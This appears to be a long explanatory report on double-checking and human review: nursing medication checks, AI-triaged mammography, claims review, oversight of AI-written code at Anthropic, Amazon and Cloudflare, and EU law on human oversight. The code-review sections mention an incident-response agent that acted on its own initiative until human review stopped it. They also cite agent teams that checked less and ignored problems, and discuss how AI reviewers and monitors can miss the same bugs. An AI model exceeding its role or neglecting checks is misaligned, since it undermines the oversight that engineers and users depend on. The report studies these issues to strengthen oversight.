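Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies of double-checking and rated only three as good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. No study examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that checks by two nurses were safer than checks by one.

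Westbrook now argues that hospitals should end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a colleague. Part of the evidence comes from an American children's intensive care unit that switched to single checks for high-risk drugs. Researchers followed 4,417 patients over 40 months and found no increase in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. But removing the second nurse also removes someone who might have noticed and reported a mistake, so reported errors could stay level even if actual errors rose. Deaths are too rare, and have too many other causes, to reveal a modest change in drug errors.

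The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and recommends keeping independent double checks, but only for selected high-risk drugs and patients. The 2026 trial offers some support for both sides. The checks worked for experienced nurses when the researchers made sure the checks were independent, but nurses said they could not work that way on a real ward.

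The time a second check takes matters as much as its benefit. A second nurse who spends six minutes checking every vitamin tablet is not watching a patient whose condition may be getting worse. That time is easier to justify for a drug that can kill at ten times the intended dose.

### Getting people to do the check

A double check is supposed to work because the two checks are independent. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined policies from 94 English hospital trusts. All required double checks for controlled drugs, but most neither emphasised nor explained that the checks should be independent. Better wording alone is unlikely to be enough, however, since the Sydney policy did explain this.

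*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* collects the reasons nurses give for skipping checks. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named workload and staff shortages, and 65% said that a second nurse was not available. Junior nurses elsewhere worried about annoying senior colleagues or seeming to question their expertise. When nurses at the British hospital were observed, they completed 11 of 15 steps more than 90% of the time, but they independently checked the dose calculation, where the second person has to think rather than compare two labels, in only 30% of cases.

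The review found only four studies of ways to get nurses to do more double checks.

| Where | What the hospital introduced | Double checks before and after | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US rehabilitation units (insulin) | Stickers for the second nurse to sign, training and posters | 35% to 72% | Patient records |
| A US children's hospital (infusion pumps) | Meetings, reminders, regular feedback, and a check built into the pause before a procedure | 0% to 90% | The hospital's quality-improvement data |
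| A large Chinese hospital (high-risk drugs) | A standard procedure with barcodes and audits | 100% afterwards, no earlier figure | Inspections and nursing records |
| A Malaysian neonatal unit (dose calculations) | Lectures, feedback, posters and a written procedure | 79.3% to 4.7% | Covert observation of nurses |

None of these studies was a randomised trial, so other changes in the hospitals may explain the results. The sticker study lasted about four weeks after the change and measured signatures, which a nurse can provide without checking anything. Double checks fell sharply in the only study in which researchers watched nurses covertly. With only four studies, this may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if records overstate how often people check.

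The Malaysian nurses improved at several other steps. They stopped double-checking calculations mainly because they could not find a second nurse or did not want to interrupt one, and training could not fix that. The infusion-pump programme instead changed the work by putting the check at a moment when the team had already stopped. It is the only one of the four with evidence of prevented errors. Staff found and corrected four mistakes in pump settings before patients received the drug.

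### Choosing which cases get a second reader

An organisation can save staff time by using a second reviewer only where an error is likely. Sweden's MASAI trial tested this in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

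ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results, in which radiologists had 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers were detected. If all of the saving came from dropping second readings, only about one mammogram in eight still had a second reader.

The important test was how many cancers the screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted "interval cancers", which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Among 105,934 women, HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard double reading, or about 82 cancers against 93. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The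 trial met its aim of showing that the AI-supported method was not worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance.

The medical reference service epocrates adds that specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group did not detect more cancers by raising more false alarms. Standard reading detected 73.8% of cancers, counting those found at screening and those that appeared later. The AI group's rate was significantly higher, at about 80% judging from the other published numbers.

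The AI group found roughly 76 more cancers at screening but had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

MASAI also cannot show the effect of selective second reading alone, because the radiologists could see the software's marks. The marks may have helped them enough to hide a loss from dropping second readers. Still, the trial is strong evidence that an organisation can remove most second checks without missing more errors, if it has a good way to choose which ones to keep and a person still looks at every case.

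An insurer could try the same approach. Suppose its AI is wrong on 200 of 10,000 claims and the first officers catch 140 of those errors, leaving 60. If a second check finds 45% of the errors the first missed, a second officer who spends three minutes on every file would catch 27 of the 60 in 500 hours. If a risk score picks out 1,200 files that contain 36 of the 60 errors, checking only those files would catch about 16 in 60 hours. The insurer would get 60% of the benefit in 12% of the time, and could use some of the time saved for slower, independent checks of the riskiest claims.

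This plan can fail if the same AI recommends a decision and rates its risk, because a claim that it has confidently misread will get a low score and won't go to a second officer. The other 24 errors in the example are of this kind. Hospitals eventually learn about missed cancers because patients become ill, but few customers tell an insurer that they were overpaid. As with audits, the insurer should therefore also send a random sample of low-risk files for a second check. A 2% sample, or 176 files a month, would contain one of the 24 errors about every two months, so it would take a long time to show that the score was failing.

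### What carries over to AI review

The Berlin experiments resemble AI review more than the hospital studies do, because participants had to decide whether to accept an automated diagnosis or look at the underlying data. But the experiments lasted about an hour, most participants were students, and nobody's livelihood depended on the result. The nurses in the hospital studies were professionals doing their normal jobs, but they were checking a colleague's work on a physical task.

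Independent checks should be much easier to arrange in an office than on a ward. A nurse has to interrupt a colleague, and the two then check the same syringe together. An insurer's software can send one claim to two officers in different buildings at different times, hiding each officer's answer from the other and the AI's recommendation from at least one of them. The insurer would need to employ enough officers to avoid the shortage of available colleagues that made the Malaysian programme fail.

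The size of the benefit in the 2026 trial is unlikely to carry over to claims review. Nurses there had more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses, while a claims officer may see three errors in 150 files, and a second officer even fewer. The finding about experience may not carry over either, since an officer with ten years of claims work may be new to the AI's mistakes. Before deciding whom to pair, the insurer could plant the same errors in files for officers working alone and in pairs, and compare novices with veterans.

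None of the hospital studies tested whether a second person prevents deliberate abuse, and in Schikora's bribery game, adding a second official made abuse worse. Individual feedback would not help much against fraud, because a dishonest pair can agree on answers that look careful.

Individual feedback is the remedy for loafing with the best experimental support. Expecting feedback was enough for the participants in Berlin, but an officer who hears nothing for six months will probably conclude that nobody is checking. The insurer would need to record each officer's answer separately and tell each one how many planted errors they caught. When an audit finds an error that two officers passed, it should count as a miss for both, so that neither reads less carefully because the other has signed.

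## Who reviews code written by AI

Most software teams already use a form of four-eyes review, and AI now writes much of the code that goes through it. A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change. A colleague reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections. Once the colleague approves, the programmer can merge the change, which adds it to the main version of the program. The service that hosts the team's code repository, such as GitHub, can block a merge until enough people have approved it.

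Larger teams also name code owners, the people they trust to approve changes to a particular part of the program. Fullstory's *How we tamed GitHub CODEOWNERS with bots* describes how the software company came to need them. When it had six engineers, any other engineer could review a change. As it grew, it listed approvers for each area in a shared document, but new engineers overlooked the list and people broke the rules by accident. The document also left unclear whether one reviewer could approve for two groups at once, which could let one person's review satisfy two requirements.

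Unlike a claims office, a software team can often revert a bad change (restore the earlier version) within minutes. But the reviewer usually reads the author's explanation along with the code, so the explanation influences how they judge it.

### How much review AI-written code gets

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened in popular open-source projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so people visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of all the pull requests.

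To test whether people neglect code written by AI, the researchers looked at repositories that had pull requests from both AI agents and people.

| | AI-written, all repositories | AI-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
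| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people reviewed AI-written and human-written requests about equally often. The overall figure is low because only about 10% of AI-written requests in the other projects had a human reviewer.

People's review comments did differ between AI-written and human-written requests. About a quarter of their comments on AI-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written requests. Excluding these instructions and routine commands to other software, people made about 43 comments per 100 AI-written requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. These counts still include remarks such as "looks good to me", which are weak evidence that anyone read the code carefully.

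Duma and colleagues count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer read and approved it without comment, because their data does not capture such reviews. The 61% may therefore include changes that someone read. It may also include proposals that a project ignored because it did not intend to merge them. The comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and companies that require approvals may behave differently from open-source projects.

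Programmers say they review AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Respondents were also twice as likely to pause a review of AI-written code because it was unclear who owned the change.

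These are reports of what people think they do. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that a person or an AI had written a proposed revision. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted the revision, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. But Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through more rounds of review with AI-generated code. Developers may be more careful with AI-written code in some settings, but a survey alone cannot establish this.

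### Anthropic's layers of review

Anthropic has described its own practice in unusual detail. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). In the company's main shared repository, merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. At five minutes per change, reading them all would keep more than 300 people busy all day.

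The Claude Code team has a separate repository and has moved most of the reading to machines. A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and shows their output. Another agent, which has not seen the work in progress, reviews the change.
2. Once the request is open, automated tests run again. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate security review follows. Nobody can merge the change until every finding has been fixed or answered with a reason.
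3. A classifier, an AI model that sorts changes by risk, decides how many people must approve.
4. Software repeats the tests with the change added to the latest version of the program, in case two changes that work separately fail together.
5. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, then to the public in stages. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems, and can switch off a feature or revert the change.

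@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, gives the rules for human approval.

| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use only | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

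Changes to some parts of the program always need human review. A second classifier can also send a change to a human reviewer when the change's risk level does not require it. This protects against changes that the main classifier wrongly rates as low-risk, but only if the two classifiers make different mistakes.

The team tests its AI reviewer every day on past pull requests that caused incidents or had to be undone, much like testing claims officers with real mistakes made by the insurer's AI. In a separate article, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, the company's deputy chief information security officer, Clinton, estimates that its automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The estimate covers only bugs that had already got past the older process, so the checks probably catch more than a third of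 all bugs. The other two-thirds of the bugs in the estimate would have got through again unless something else had stopped them.

The AI reviewer also missed bugs that it was able to find. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction in a night. When the team traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging, about 59% had been there since the first round, so the reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed the rules for repeat reviews, the share of pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. A reviewer that stopped reporting bugs would also reduce the number of rounds, so the team tracks how many known bugs the reviewer finds.

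Clinton writes that staff across the company log every automated approval with the reasoning behind it, and that people re-examine a sample weighted towards riskier changes. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", in which people must approve their comments. Security staff also try to get malicious changes past these reviewers. These checks apply the sampling audits and planted errors described in earlier sections to an AI reviewer. Clinton does not report the sample's size or how many bad approvals people have found in it.

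### Who counts as the human reviewer

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a product that posts its review findings on a pull request, and as late as October 2026 people still had to approve the changes themselves. On 23 November the company launched Claude Ship, which includes an agent called Claude Approvals. A team writes its approval policy in ordinary language and stores it in the repository, and the agent approves any change the policy allows. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) explains that, with the right settings, a change can merge without anyone touching it.

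Under the Claude Code team's own rules, an AI approval cannot replace a human one. Low-risk changes need no human approval, but a change that requires approval from two people still needs both, however many AI agents have approved it. Anthropic's training material *AI in the PR review loop* is stricter about ordinary pull requests. It tells organisations that use Anthropic's AI reviewer to require a code owner's approval as well.

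Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that the company advises most customers to start in observe-only mode, in which the agent reports what it would have decided. A team can then compare the agent's decisions with those of human reviewers. Overall agreement is a poor test, because people approve most changes and an agent that approves everything would usually agree with them. A better test is what the agent would have decided on changes that people rejected or later reverted.

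It is less clear whether the person who told the AI what to write counts as a reviewer. Wang's stated goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, "who can be the author". According to Spargo, in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, Claude Ship lets customers specify whether the developer who created a change counts towards the human approvals they require.

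A developer might ask Claude to delete accounts inactive for one year when the company's policy says two. Claude writes the code as asked, and the tests pass because Claude wrote them from the same instruction. The developer might have noticed if Claude had misread the instruction, but is much less likely to notice their own mistake. A colleague who knew the policy could catch it. Requiring a colleague's approval also prevents a dishonest developer from acting alone. Counting the developer as the reviewer is therefore reasonable only where the main danger is a mistake by the AI.

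The Claude Code team has a norm, "You land it, you own it", under which whoever merges a small or medium-sized change usually repairs it if it breaks. Incident reviews examine the whole system rather than assigning blame. The norm addresses the concern about unclear ownership in the survey by Rahman and colleagues. It also gives developers a reason to read the code, since repairing a bad change can take an hour and checking it only a few minutes. But this incentive works only for faults that appear while the developer is still around and that someone can trace to the change.

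### Reading the code or measuring the results

Wang argues for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, is most likely to catch it, instead of asking whether a human read the code. The team therefore tries to minimise the total time people spend on each change, including both reviewing it and repairing anything it breaks. If reverts or incidents rise, the team has only moved the work from review to repair. From June to September 2026, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%.

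Much of the evidence about nominal review supports this argument. Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight also supports it, because the definition depends on reducing harm, and measuring reverts comes closer to measuring that than counting signatures does.

The revert figures are weaker evidence than they seem, though. If a team goes from merging 1,000 changes a month and reverting 5% of them (50) to merging 2,000 and reverting 3% (60), its revert rate falls by 40%, but users experience more bad changes. The rate could also fall this much without any improvement in review, if the team still merges its 1,000 ordinary changes and reverts 50 of them, but adds 1,000 trivial ones and reverts only ten. Better AI models could also have reduced the number of bugs. To separate these explanations, the team would have to report revert rates for each risk level.

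Reverts also count only the mistakes somebody has noticed. Users will notice a broken button within an hour, but a security hole may stay hidden for a year. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in which Anthropic merged more than 3,000 changes to speed up its website and desktop app. Claude wrote the fixes and people approved every one. The company says none caused an incident for customers or a rollback. By the rule Lijo used, 3,000 changes without an incident show with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below 0.1%. At 30,000 changes a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 30 incidents a day.

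An experiment could measure how much human approval adds. Anthropic could send a random half of its low-risk changes to a human reviewer and merge the rest after automated checks. If the true revert rates were 1% with a reviewer and 1.5% without, about 7,700 changes in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. If one change in 100,000 caused a disaster with human approval and two in 100,000 did without it, detecting the difference would take more than two million changes in each group, or about five months of everything merged into the company's main repository. If the disasters took a year to appear, the result would come a year later. Revert rates are therefore a reasonable guide to common mistakes, but a team has to decide which rare disasters to guard against before it has evidence of this kind.

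The Tech Portal adds that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the figures. The company has the best access to the data, but it also has a commercial interest in the figures because they promote a product it sells.

The team says it lacks a circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. Until then, the team depends on someone noticing a bad trend on a dashboard and acting on it.

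A simple mechanism could tighten the review rules when too many changes are reverted. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a week without human approval and normally reverts ten. If it tightened the rules whenever reverts reached 20 in a week, random variation would cause a false alarm about once every five or six years. If the true revert rate doubled, the alarm would have a better than even chance of going off in the first week and about a 78% chance within two. The mechanism would not help with security holes that nobody has found.

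Code review also spreads knowledge of the code, which Wang lists as one of its two purposes, alongside finding bugs. Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete picture of the program, and the team says nobody needs one, because Claude can write an up-to-date explanation of any part within minutes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) presents this as a claim that other programmers are now testing. The people who must approve the most dangerous changes may come to rely on Claude's explanation of code that Claude also wrote. If the explanation repeats a mistake in the code, they may not know the code well enough to notice.

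### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon decided to require a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which summarises a Financial Times report. In March 2026 the newspaper obtained an internal email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that the availability of Amazon's website and related systems had "not been good recently". An internal briefing mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked partly to changes made with generative AI.

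The Financial Times had earlier reported on an outage at Amazon's cloud business that involved Kiro, the company's own AI coding agent. Amazon normally required a second person to approve the kind of change at issue, but reportedly did not in that case. Amazon blamed user error rather than the AI, saying an engineer had broader permissions than intended.

Amazon also disputed the March report, saying that only one of the incidents under discussion had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. In *Scaling Software Engineering with AI*, an Amazon engineer who writes the newsletter *Strategize Your Career* mentions the company's public correction and advises readers to be sceptical of news about large companies that does not come directly from an insider.

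Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Amazon holds the incident records. The two accounts of the Kiro outage could both be true, since an engineer can have too much access and an AI agent can use that access badly. A second person might have stopped the change in either case. Nobody appears to have done a four-eyes review, so the outage is not evidence that such reviews fail on AI-written code. If Amazon is right about the later incidents, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have prevented them.

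Even a well-founded rule would run into a shortage of senior engineers. A senior engineer might have to sign off the work of five colleagues who each use AI to produce six changes a day. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, that is ten hours of reading a day, on top of any other work. The company's most expensive reviewers would then probably review the code in name only. The newsletter gives a first-hand example from 2023, when a team at Ring, Amazon's home-security business, relied on long checklists and several leaders' approvals for each release. It argues that these gave everyone a false sense of security and that automated tests would have protected the systems better.

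### Can an AI be the second pair of eyes?

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without tiring or holding back for fear of offending the author. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the AI classifier blocked far more of them than people did. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that, in real sessions the company had flagged for closer study, harmful actions that users had not asked for were more than twice as likely when people approved each step by hand. These results do not show that an AI can replace a good code reviewer, because recognising a destructive command is easier than finding a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of code.

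The main worry is that the AI writing the code and the AI reviewing it will miss the same things. Clinton writes that Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", because each has a narrow task and works separately. Narrow tasks do help, since an agent that looks only for security flaws may find one that a general reviewer would overlook. Working separately also keeps one agent from simply accepting another's conclusion, as the staff at Citibank did.

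However, two copies of one AI model have had exactly the same training, so working separately does not make their misses independent. In Litvak's test of AI peer review, the errors that every system missed were all omissions, which gives some reason for concern. Anthropic could test Clinton's claim by giving its agents the same known bugs and counting how many they all miss.

Voting can hide subtle bugs even when the agents do not share blind spots. The Claude Code team posts a finding only if enough agents agree with it, which spares developers many false alarms. But if each agent recognises a bug less than half of the time, a majority vote of independent agents is less likely to catch it than a single agent. For the riskiest code, a team could send a finding to a person even if only one agent reports it, and accept more false alarms.

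AI agents can also leave the checking to one another, much as people do when they share responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied software and consulting tasks on which teams of AI agents behaved less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring problems or passing them on. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the others. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

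These results suggest that a company should not assume five AI reviewers are safer than one. It should assign particular dangers to particular agents, as Anthropic does with its separate security review, and measure what each agent adds. Srinivasan and colleagues did not study Anthropic's review system, so it is not known whether its agents check less when others are present.

An AI reviewer that shares few blind spots with the code's author can help catch mistakes, but it is less suitable as the second person in a rule against abuse. The developers who configure it can usually change its instructions, so a team needs a person outside their control to approve changes to the approval policy. An investigator also cannot call an AI agent as a witness or hold it liable for negligence. Human review can also stop an AI agent that goes beyond its role. Clinton describes an incident-response agent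 that took steps on its own initiative towards getting a fix released, until a human review stopped it.

### What other companies have disclosed

Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, built a similar system for its own engineers. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how up to seven AI reviewers examine each change, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. The system approves clean code and blocks changes with serious problems. Cloudflare built it partly because engineers had often waited hours for a first human review.

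Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. Total downtime is somewhat better evidence that automatic approval did no harm than the share of reverted changes, because adding many trivial changes can lower that share but not total downtime. This is still a before-and-after comparison, and Intercom may have improved its testing at the same time.

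In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer describes a client that now accepts an AI tool's approval as sufficient for any merge. The developer regrets the change because they had used reviews to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system and to practise explaining technical preferences. A team with this policy could still ask people to read a random sample of merged changes, which would preserve some of that learning and show how often the AI approves bad code.

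Describing a review process is easier than showing that it works. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. External reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case pointed out that it asserted human oversight without demonstrating it.

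## What the law requires an organisation to show

A law on human review can require an organisation to involve a person in a decision, to make that person's review effective, or to show an outsider that the review is effective. An insurer, for example, can meet the first requirement with a signature on each file. To meet the second, it needs officers who catch errors, and to meet the third, it needs evidence that a regulator, judge or auditor can examine.

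| Demand | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A person takes part | Article 22 of the GDPR, read literally |
| That person's part is effective | Article 22 as regulators read it; Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act |
| The organisation shows this to an outsider | The GDPR's accountability rule and the AI Act's duties to keep records; for AI developers' safety measures in general, California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and the White House Accord |

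### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, so on a literal reading any human step would satisfy it. Regulators read it more strictly. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, has consistently said that human involvement must be meaningful.

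In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, suggests looking at the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A regulator visiting a claims office could check authority in a few minutes by asking an officer to pay a claim that the AI has recommended refusing. Diligence is much harder to check because it concerns what the officer did with a particular file.

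The Dutch regulator's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), addresses the people who design the review separately from the "assessors" who carry it out. This is useful because designers decide what an assessor can do on screen, such as reject a result, but only the assessor can check the evidence in each case, such as invoices.

Article 22 has exceptions that let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with adequate safeguards allows it, or the person has consented. Even then, people can usually ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. By then the software has already issued a refusal, so the reviewer is inclined to agree with it unless the organisation hides the result.

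In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. The court held that the score itself could be an automated decision if the bank's final decision drew decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, infer that a bank could train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias, comply fully with the AI Act, and still breach Article 22 because the officers follow the score.

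The third demand, also in the GDPR, is that organisations demonstrate that they comply. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a person really made a decision, so an insurance claimant who had to prove that nobody read her file would nearly always lose. The GDPR puts the burden on the insurer instead, which will lose, as Uber did in Amsterdam, if it kept no record of the review. But the insurer only has to produce this proof when a regulator investigates or a customer sues, and most customers never sue.

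### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

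- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this list corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. The list does not cover whether overseers have enough time or want to prevent harm.

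The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That support could include enough time for each file, but the article does not mention time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and cooperate with the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is a short time in which to find a lawyer and sue.

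The duty to monitor covers the AI system but not the people overseeing it. An insurer could comply fully with this duty and learn that the AI's error rate had doubled, without learning that its officers had stopped reading what they were meant to review. Article 26 also treats banks and other financial institutions as having met the duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law. Insurers would normally qualify, so the quality of their monitoring depends on rules that mostly predate AI.

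Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the handling of repair claims. The articles would therefore probably not cover an AI that reads repair invoices, though they would cover the same insurer's system for pricing health policies. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

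Systems on the list that pose no significant risk are exempt, and providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies. One of the conditions covers software that analyses patterns in decisions people have already made, provided it is not meant to replace or influence their assessment without proper human review. For example, a school might use software to compare a teacher's finished grades with earlier ones and flag any that are unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can defeat this condition, because a teacher may change the flagged grades simply because the software flagged them. Article 14 does not apply to exempt systems, so their providers have no duty to make anyone aware of automation bias. Under the 2026 amendments, providers must still document their assessment and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

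### A later start date

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

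Many systems will remain outside the rules even then, because the rules cover a system already in use on the start date only once someone significantly changes its design. A health insurer that begins using a pricing system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could keep using it indefinitely without meeting either article. Public authorities, however, must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030.

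The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. A separate requirement to train overseers of high-risk systems remains. Under the regulation, the Commission is also expected to publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could clarify what "necessary support" means.

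### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no other EU law that names a cognitive bias, and they see two problems with the requirement.

One problem is that the duty falls only on the provider, although deployers also control some of the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to screen design, tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people must answer for their decisions. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but it cannot stop an insurer from giving each employee 150 files a day. The imbalance comes from product safety law, which concentrates on the manufacturer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. They call this reading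 plausible, but no court has yet had reason to decide the question.

The arrangement may also encourage providers to warn too much. A provider could protect itself by displaying "this recommendation may be wrong" on every file. The warning would cost the provider almost nothing, but it would not help employees find the bad recommendations. If it made them reject sound ones, the insurer and its customers would bear the losses.

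The other problem is enforcement. Awareness is a state of mind, and a provider might argue that it has done its part by supplying a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that nobody absorbs doesn't provide it. They suggest that evidence of automation bias could show that the provider or deployer had failed. But one wrong approval proves little, since careful people also make mistakes. To show a bias, an investigator needs many decisions and preferably an experiment, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too expensive to run after the event. They conclude that courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings, the working conditions and the times recorded for each decision.

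An organisation that already plants errors could produce better evidence with little extra work. Suppose an insurer plants errors in 200 files, and software randomly picks 100 of them to show the AI's wrong recommendation. If employees catch 80 errors in the files without a recommendation and 50 in the files with one, the recommendation has lowered the catch rate by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 13 points. This comparison measures the effect of automation bias directly, so the insurer doesn't have to establish what the employees were aware of.

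The method works only where someone knows the right answer. In Laux and Ruschemeier's recruitment example, the provider treats its system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but the employer may still reasonably consider the selection fair. With such small groups, chance alone could explain the result. If every candidate had the same 35% chance of an invitation, the system would invite fewer women than men about 41% of the time. EU discrimination law also sets no fixed percentage, so it is hard to say whether a recruiter who accepted this list was biased towards the AI or made the right decision.

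Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to bind both providers and deployers, and to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. This would keep the rules up to date, but organisations would have to interpret conflicting findings, such as those on asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

### Checklists and experiments

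Someone still has to decide whether a particular organisation complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range.

An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that the organisation has told overseers about automation bias, that they have had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. This is quick, and a small company can do it without hiring a psychologist. But an organisation can pass without its overseers catching any errors. Cigna could have ticked a box confirming that a qualified doctor with the authority to approve claims had signed every refusal. An auditor could also always add more items to the list, such as skills, shift lengths or working conditions.

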